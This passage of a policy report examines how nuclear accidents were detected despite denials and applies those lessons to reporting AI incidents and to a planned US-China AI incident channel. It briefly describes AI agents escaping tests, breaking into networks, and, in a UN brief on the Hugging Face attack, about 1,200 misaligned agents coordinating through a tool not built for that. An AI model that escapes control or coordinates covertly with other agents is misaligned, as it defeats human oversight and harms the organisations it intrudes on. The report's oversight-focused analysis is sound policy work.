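The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Swedish experts worked out what had happened. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters to check that other countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests. The institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had leaked, and wind records showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and drawn up a list of possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

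*Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, reports that suspicion first fell on the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, because it was closer. Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and got no confirmation, but that evening the Soviet Union announced the explosion, almost three days after it happened, according to the Kyiv Post. Sweden didn't need to identify the reactor to make the denial hard to sustain.

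The Swedish authorities could have known sooner. Radiation had begun to rise at some of the country's permanent monitoring stations on 27 April, but they didn't start collecting the readings systematically until the 28th.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) under the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. After an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border, a state must "forthwith notify" the agency and the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and can provide further details in confidence. Each party must keep a contact point available at all times. China signed on the first day, and the convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early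 Notification Convention)*. The convention doesn't provide for inspectors or fines. The Soviet Union had just shown how hard such an accident was to hide, which probably helped governments reach agreement.

Governments and companies may not admit to an accident even after others detect it. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and European laboratories compared readings through an informal network called the Ring of Five. A study that used data from 176 stations in 29 countries named Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel, as a likely source, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs Mayak, denied this in 2017 and again in 2019. It said inspectors had found no trace of an accident and tests on 250 employees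 had shown no excess exposure. No country had accepted responsibility by 2020, when *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* was published.

The ruthenium case suggests that d in the model should be the probability that outsiders both notice an incident and trace it convincingly enough to impose consequences. If they notice 95% of incidents but can trace only half of those to a source, d is about 0.48, and concealment is still the better strategy in the starting case.

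### A network that rivals share

The monitoring network for nuclear tests is the most ambitious attempt to detect what a government might hide. It has 337 facilities, more than 90% of them running, that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactivity. It has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. All the states that have signed the test-ban treaty receive the location, time and size of a suspected test within hours. The budget is about $130 million a year. The United States and China can receive the data because they have signed the treaty, although neither has ratified it.

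Governments can still interfere with the sensors on their own territory. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian weapons test site killed five people. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that within days, five of Russia's seven radioactivity stations had stopped sending data. Russian officials blamed network problems, and the deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary anyway. Russia also told the IAEA that the notification convention did not apply, because the facility was not peaceful. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis argued in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that one country could not hide an event by withholding its data, because the network has too many stations elsewhere.

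Small events cause a different problem, because the monitoring network may be unable to identify them. In February 2026 a senior US official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, citing data from a station in Kazakhstan. China called the claim "entirely unfounded". The station had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, but both were far smaller than the network is built to identify, which is an explosion equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. The CTBTO said it could not determine their cause from that data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The treaty provides ways to settle disputed claims, including inspections, but only after it enters into force, as Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* explains.

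### What outsiders could see of an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of an air filter that picks up traces of every large accident. But some AI incidents leave evidence outside the company responsible, and different people hold it:

| Incident | Who outside might notice | What they probably can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another organisation | The victim, its security firm or a cloud provider | Who ran the agent, and whether anyone ordered the attack |
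| A released model has a dangerous ability | Independent testers, in any country if the weights are open | Whether anyone has used it |
| An agent misbehaves in public | Other users of the website or software project | Whether a person was directing it |
| A user gets help with a weapon in a private chat | Possibly the police, much later | What the model contributed |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Possibly nobody, until the thief uses or sells them | When and how the theft happened |
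| An agent almost escapes during an internal test | Nobody, unless an employee talks | Everything |

Victims' logs are the closest equivalent to the Swedish instruments. They can record when an intruder arrived, from which addresses, and what it opened, and victims can keep them without the developer's permission. This also works between rivals, because Chinese and American power companies can each monitor their own networks for the other country's AI agents. Identifying who is behind an intrusion is harder, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

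Cloud and security firms serve many customers, so they can spot incidents that affect several organisations. A security firm that finds the same odd sequence of commands at a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Osaka can recognise that the two are connected, while each victim sees only what happened on its own systems. But these firms also have reasons to keep quiet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also develop AI models, so a warning might implicate a large customer or their own AI developers. A firm may also need a client's permission to share its logs.

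Tests of released models show what the models could do, but not what they have done. Public traces, such as an agent's posts or code contributions, are easy to collect but also easy to fake, because people can pose as agents and agents can post under people's names.

These sources provide little evidence about a model that only its developer uses. If there is no chance of discovery, the condition for reporting becomes H > R, meaning that a company that considers only its own interests will report only if the help is worth more than the trouble. Remedies other than outside detection are therefore most needed for near misses and the internal use of unreleased models.

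Even when an attack hits outsiders, investigators need a way to connect the victim's evidence with the developer's. The victim could send the developer the times of the intrusion and a few of the commands it recorded, and the developer could search its own logs for a match without handing them over. This would reveal little about the victim's network or the model. But a dishonest developer could deny a match, leaving outsiders with evidence of an incident and no confirmation of its source, much as European laboratories were after they detected ruthenium.

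### Making it easier to speak up

Legal protection lowers R. A law could bar courts from using an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to lawsuits, and that a reporting scheme that did so would be unlikely to succeed. The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argues that reporting reduces the danger of lawsuits, because a company that reports problems and fixes them has evidence that it acted reasonably. That is true of careful companies, but it offers less to a company whose report would show that managers had ignored earlier warnings, which is the kind of report a regulator needs.

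The protection should go only to companies that report before a journalist calls. In the table of thresholds, the required chance of discovery falls to 30% if R is halved for everyone, and to 20% if it is halved only for companies that report.

Confidential or anonymised reports also lower R, mainly by reducing embarrassment. Anonymity is hard to keep in an industry with so few frontier developers. If a notice describes an agent that can take over a corporate network in an afternoon, experts will quickly guess whose it is. Confidentiality also does little to hide capabilities when the recipient is a rival government. The sender can limit what it reveals by describing the affected software and how to block the attack, but not how the agent works.

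Whistleblower protection raises d, and is the main way to raise it for events that leave no trace outside the company. Suppose 50 employees know about a near miss and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the total rises to about 64%, above the 53% at which the company is better off reporting the near miss itself. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because they have the same fears and hold the same stock options. The company can also tell fewer people. If only five know, the chance that at least one reports it is below 10%, even at 2% each.

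California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. An employee who warned a rival government directly could be prosecuted for espionage, so in practice protected warnings have to go first to the employee's own authorities, which then decide whether to pass them on. Recipients also have to protect their sources. Lencucha and Bandara pointed out in 2021 that WHO had to tell governments the sources of its unofficial reports, which exposed the informants to punishment.

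Offering help in return for notice has the best evidence behind it, from the meningitis vaccines. In an AI incident, the affected country could share its logs with the developer, provide technical staff to help stop the agent, and promise not to restrict the company's products merely because it reported. South Africa, by contrast, faced travel restrictions after it reported the Omicron variant. Such a promise may be hard to believe, since research cited by Lencucha and Bandara found that over 30% of governments ignored WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic. They suggest a fund for countries that report and then suffer from restrictions, but note that an existing World Bank facility for outbreaks paid out slowly.

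Governments and companies also lose interest in sharing warnings when others take the benefits. Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples after learning that drug companies were patenting modified versions of its viruses. An AI company would probably react the same way if it warned of a new jailbreak and a competitor used the details to lure away its customers.

### Can protection coexist with accountability?

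Critics can object that all these remedies weaken public accountability. Confidential reports keep customers from learning which products are dangerous. Legal protection may let a careless company avoid liability by reporting a problem, and offering help in exchange for a warning may reward the company for causing the problem. Even a whistleblower channel can lead someone who would have gone to a newspaper to report instead to an office that takes no action.

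The reply is that no one can hold a company accountable for an incident they don't know about. If a company would otherwise have stayed silent, a confidential report lets a regulator act without taking anything from the public. The law can also limit the protection by covering the report but not the conduct, ending the protection if the report is late or false, or having it expire after a fixed period. Help can be limited to stopping the harm, with no money for the company.

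This reply is convincing for near misses, which have no victims and outsiders would seldom hear of anyway. It is weaker once someone has been hurt, because victims need the facts to protect themselves and to claim compensation. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide a breach, only the hackers know about it. After an intrusion, the affected organisation should hear at once, and the public should hear as soon as publishing the details would no longer help other attackers.

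Secrecy also makes it hard to check the regulator. An office could receive 50 reports of the same fault and do nothing, and voters would never find out. Publishing the number of reports and the action taken would help, as would letting an independent auditor read a random sample of the confidential files.

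## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China intend to use the incident channel to warn each other quickly when an AI system causes a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November 2026 that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

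### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks led to little, and analysts disagree about why. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), attributes this to a mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political and foreign policy officials, with the conversation drifting into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Americans as generalists too, because they came from the National Security Council and the State Department rather than from a body that could test frontier models. The talks did not continue under Trump.

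In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's, and their governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

They attribute the revival of the talks to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing therefore knew that an American company had a powerful hacking tool and that Chinese defenders could not use it to check their own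 systems.

After the Beijing summit in May, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI without giving its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took about four months to start.

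The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, reported that the dialogue was chaired by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade. Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later, and the two governments announced the channel on 25 and 26 September.

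### Two versions of one agreement

Washington and Beijing each published a short summary. Berkowitz (2026) reported the American wording in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Xinhua (2026) gave the Chinese wording in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
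| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Under that meaning, the channel would not cover an ordinary coding agent that accidentally entered a foreign network. Neither government has suggested reading the term that way, but the first notification template should include a sentence specifying which meaning applies.

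Neither summary gives a threshold for how serious an incident has to be. Bessent has since spoken of "serious" incidents, and udn's account refers to major sudden ones. According to EconoTimes, Bessent also said each government would notify the other about its own models. This arrangement works when one company runs the model on its own servers. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would be expected to report the incident.

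The Chinese account of the leaders' talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), doesn't mention the channel. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other, and that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but didn't name it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

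### What November added

In the 10 November speech that The Straits Times reported, Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss testing methods and "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. He spoke of the incident channel as already agreed. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

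Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account gives no further details on AI and again does not mention the channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

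Trump told NBC that day that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on superintelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but again gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

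Bessent made the most specific claim on the same day. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes it. In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but possibly not the second.

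Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. If nobody specifies which decisions must stay with people, Liao said, commanders under pressure may simply approve whatever the machine recommends, leaving humans "involved" but without much influence.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn, with the trade negotiators again preparing it. There is no confirmation that officials met that day, or of any result on the channel's threshold, staff or procedures.

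### How one notification would travel

Take the earlier example of an American company's AI agent that breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. With a working channel, events might go like this:

1. **Company.** The developer finds the intrusion in its logs, stops the agent and tells the US government. This step already has a gap, because California's law sends reports to a state office. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need national systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.
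2. **National authority.** American officials check the facts, decide whether the case meets the threshold, and agree with the intelligence agencies on what they can reveal.
3. **Counterpart.** A duty officer in Washington sends a notice to a named office in Beijing. It gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the systems it reached and whether it is still running.
4. **Technical questions.** The Chinese office passes the notice to people who understand it, and they ask what they need to know. Did the agent create new accounts? Did it leave software behind?
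5. **Reply.** The Americans answer. The Chinese side confirms what it has found in the power company's logs and whether it has shut the agent out.
6. **Review.** Some weeks later, both sides compare timelines and fix whatever slowed them down.

A long chain like this fails easily. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Raising each step to 98% raises the overall success rate to about 89%. Most of that improvement would have to come from routine work, such as keeping contact lists current and ensuring that someone on the night shift reads English or Chinese.

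Beijing could also make first contact, because under the reporting rules described earlier it could learn of the intrusion days before Washington. It would then ask whether the intruder is American. If each government only notifies the other about its own models, as Bessent described it, the channel has no obvious place for that question. The channel should allow such questions, because one that included a few addresses and times could prompt the developer to search its logs much sooner.

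The government receiving the notice may also doubt that the intrusion was an accident, since a government that had ordered it could send the same notice. A notice is more credible if it includes information that would ruin a real operation, such as the addresses the agent used, the accounts it had taken over and how to lock it out. A spy agency wouldn't normally give its target these details. They don't prove innocence, since an agency might sacrifice one operation to protect another, but they are better evidence than a denial and they also help the defenders.

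### Trigger, staff and duties

Experts have suggested different triggers for using the channel. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked on the channel in more detail than most. Its provisional recommendations, in Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, cover discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property and that need an urgent, large-scale response.

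Triolo and Chan were giving examples and not drafting a rule. Still, if officials used each suggestion as the test for incidents between the two countries, they would probably get these answers:

| Incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Danger needing a large urgent response (Elmgren and Koh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens non-public files on a government health website, as in the Medicare case | Yes | No | No |
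| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Defenders stop an agent inside a power company before it does damage | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Criminals steal a frontier model's weights but have not used them | No | Not yet | Yes |

A channel that used only Chan's trigger would often open too late for a warning to help. Triolo's trigger would produce many more messages, most of them minor. That is acceptable if minor notices go to technical staff and only the most serious go to top leaders, similar to the tiers described earlier. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

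Staffing the channel is difficult. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that decision-makers lack the expertise to evaluate a frontier model and most people who have it lack the power to decide anything. In Washington, CAISI has the most experience testing models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's backing but only a small staff, in a department that does not usually deal with AI. In Beijing, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks.

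Elmgren and Koh suggest one workable pairing, in which the State Department leads on the American side with CAISI as its technical arm, and the foreign ministry leads on the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. So far the governments have instead put the dialogue under trade negotiators. Those negotiators could still hand the channel to other agencies, and they probably should, because a Treasury official who specializes in tariffs would be of limited help with an urgent question about what an AI agent left on a server.

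Nobody has said what a government must do when it receives an alert. Four duties would cover most of what is needed: acknowledging the message within about an hour, keeping it confidential, answering basic technical questions, and telling the other side if the alarm turns out to be false. None of these requires a government to admit fault or let anyone inspect its laboratories.

### The IAPS proposals

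Elmgren and Koh wrote before the September agreement, when no channel of this kind existed. They want a narrow bilateral channel that carries only technical facts and imposes no enforceable commitments. It would deal with shared dangers such as accidents, loss of control, and theft or misuse by third parties. Attacks that one government blames on the other would go through other channels. Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts tend to break down first in a political quarrel. Both governments would formally recognise it and provide for its renewal, and staff would keep it ready through regular non-emergency exchanges.

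Regular use is probably the most valuable feature of the channel. Staff who exchange a routine notice every week learn each other's vocabulary and find wrong phone numbers before an emergency. Routine traffic also makes each message less alarming, whereas the first message after two years of silence will look like a crisis regardless of its content.

The voluntary design has a clear weakness. By the reasoning in the previous section, governments stay silent when they expect to get away with it, and a voluntary channel doesn't change that expectation. Elmgren and Koh reply, in effect, that a modest channel is better than none and takes few resources. They also argue against waiting until both countries have good domestic reporting, because that could take too long. Both arguments are sound, but they support the channel as a way to pass on warnings that a government already wants to give, and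 another mechanism is needed to obtain the warnings it would rather withhold.

A second IAPS report, by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, designs the standing forum around the channel. The forum would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
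- setting up the notification procedures
- consulting and reviewing after an incident

Officials use the definitions to decide when to send a notice, and the reviews to check whether the definitions worked. The reviews are the easiest part to neglect, but they are also how officials would learn whether a recipient ignored a notice or never understood it.

The military has a larger role in this forum than in the channel Elmgren proposed with Koh. The forum would include military and civilian cybersecurity representatives, and the two governments would adapt existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. The two designs are compatible if a civilian office handles ordinary notices and the two militaries discuss drones and ships separately. A single office doing both would probably stop working whenever the militaries stopped talking to each other.

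### What older channels suggest

Berkowitz noted that commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried text rather than speech, which left a written record and gave translators time to work. Operators tested it around the clock. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, before anyone in Moscow could mistake them for an intervention. A notice about a runaway AI agent would serve much the same purpose, by explaining the incident before the other government could mistake it for a deliberate act.

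Most AI incidents are too minor for a direct line between leaders. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a closer model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, staffed day and night to exchange notices in fixed formats. According to Elmgren and Koh, the American centre has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI centre could pair State with CAISI in the same way. The United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START by early 2023, and staff with that much practice are unlikely to mislay an unusual message.

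A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The agreement is separate from New START, so it remained in force when the treaty expired in February 2026, although this doesn't prove that both governments have sent every notice since.

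Launch notices serve the sender, who does not want a test mistaken for an attack. China had the same reason to warn the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, when the two countries had no comparable treaty. The parallel with AI is limited because a military schedules its missile tests, while a company finds out about a runaway agent afterwards. But if a company loses control of an agent, its government also has a strong interest in not looking like an attacker.

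A notice helps only if it reaches the people who have to interpret the event. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the information never reached the Russian radar crews, and the resulting alarm went up to President Yeltsin. Similarly, a correct notice about an AI incident could sit in a diplomat's inbox while engineers at the power company prepare for an attack.

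Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate link between the defence ministries went unused during Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the Chinese balloon incident of 2023. Arranging a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent that takes an afternoon to get through a corporate network would finish long before the call took place.

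These failures were mostly political. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials in 1999 and 2001 probably did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. This is a reason to give technical staff permission in advance to acknowledge a notice and answer a short list of factual questions. For example, an engineer could confirm that an address belongs to a Chinese power company without committing Beijing to a view of the incident.

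The US-China maritime consultations, in which officers discuss safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, offer more hope. Godek and Elmgren cite them as evidence that the two countries can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value. The consultations have lasted, with interruptions. China called them off after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in 2024. They are a good precedent for the reviews but a weak one for the emergency line, because the calls still went unanswered when the aircraft collided in 2001, three years after the agreement.

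Civilian control offers only partial protection. In 2022 China also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking, both of which were civilian. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The current tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to CNA, whose analysts expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions in kind. If the trade talks collapse over an issue unrelated to AI, such as soybeans, the incident channel could stop working too. Separating its daily operation from the trade negotiations would be an easy precaution, and the governments could do it at the next summit.

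### The dispute over what the talks are for

Some Americans want the talks to produce limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that the talks should aim for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both positions, think both are too ambitious. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making concessions. Red lines could come later, once there is some trust.

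Technical exchange has the advantage that it can start now. An arms-control agreement would require each side to inspect the other's laboratories, which neither would currently allow. A shared test for dangerous biology skills is useful to both even if they agree on nothing else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safeguard because it sees the value in it rather than because the other has promised to do the same.

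The case for constraints is that some dangers come from what a developer chooses to build. If a laboratory decides to train a model that it may be unable to control, exchanging best practices will not stop it, and a notification will only inform the other government. This limits what the channel can do, but it is hardly an argument against having one. McGuire himself said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks.

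Many Chinese commentators distrust American motives. The columnist Chen Xia expected only "toothless" clauses from the September talks and argued that Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries permanently at a disadvantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui is probably right, since Bessent said much the same on CNBC, where he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

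Chinese scholars who favour cooperation also set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting and early warning but says China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using safety as a reason to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University prefers narrow projects, including exercises in which both countries work through the same simulated AI emergency, together or in parallel. Exercises would suit the channel particularly well because they test its contact lists and translations without requiring either country to reveal a real weakness.

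One American fear is that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. It could ask for looser chip controls, for instance, or threaten to suspend the channel when Washington tightens them. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, because then neither gains by threatening to withdraw. They see some signs of this. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, which removes the most obvious things to bargain over.

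The other American fear is that notifications will leak secrets. Asia Society points out that Chinese hacking of US infrastructure and copying of American models make cyber operations especially sensitive. Yet a cyber incident is the most likely reason to use the channel. Asia Society suggests that technical exchanges may be easier to begin with biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, because neither country wants third parties to get help with such weapons. Starting there could build some habits of cooperation, but it would not prepare anyone for the runaway agent. To prepare for that, officials need to agree beforehand on a short template that lists what a cyber notice contains and leaves out how the model works. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

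## Sharing warnings through international bodies and groups of states

The US-China incident channel connects only those two governments. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital in Kenya, or criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to attack one in Brazil, the warning has to reach the victims some other way. Several international bodies could help, but most are suited only to assessment or only to notification. Assessment bodies spend months collecting research and agreeing on what it shows. Notification networks pass on news of an incident within hours, often before anyone fully understands it.

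### Slow assessment

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. AI changes too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so the team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

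China has had an adviser on the report from the start. The United States supported the first edition but did not endorse the second, and Russia does not take part. The report still gives experts in rival countries a common starting point. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it to identify AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as the dangers that most need attention.

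The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly adopted the panel's mandate, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. It asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and let the panel add thematic briefs when the panel thinks they are needed. The panel also updates member states up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

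The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They serve three-year terms independently of their governments. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, although the panel includes American, Chinese and Russian members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus. That rule makes the findings harder to dismiss but also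 delays them, so the panel's own warnings may come too late.

On 21 September the panel showed that it can publish between annual reports by issuing a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief, in which the panel found that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: agents with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, partly through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents.

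The brief appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, even though the panel released it unedited to reach world leaders in New York. That is quick for a committee of 40 scientists but too late to help a company with an intruder on its network. The brief can still help other developers avoid the same mistakes. It does not predict a severe loss of control. Bengio told reporters that scientists must separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

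Slow assessment is better suited to harms that build up gradually. The preliminary report links chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Such harm doesn't begin with a sudden event that calls for an immediate notice, so governments lose less by waiting for a careful review. But the panel analyses existing research and covers only non-military AI, so it cannot warn about a dangerous model that a company has kept secret, or about a military one.

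Governments discussed the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants attended (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*), but it did not create a duty for one state to warn another. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

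The consultations before the meeting were more informative. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Safety and capacity-building are hard to separate for a country with three cybersecurity specialists, because it may have nobody who can act on a warning.

### Fast notification

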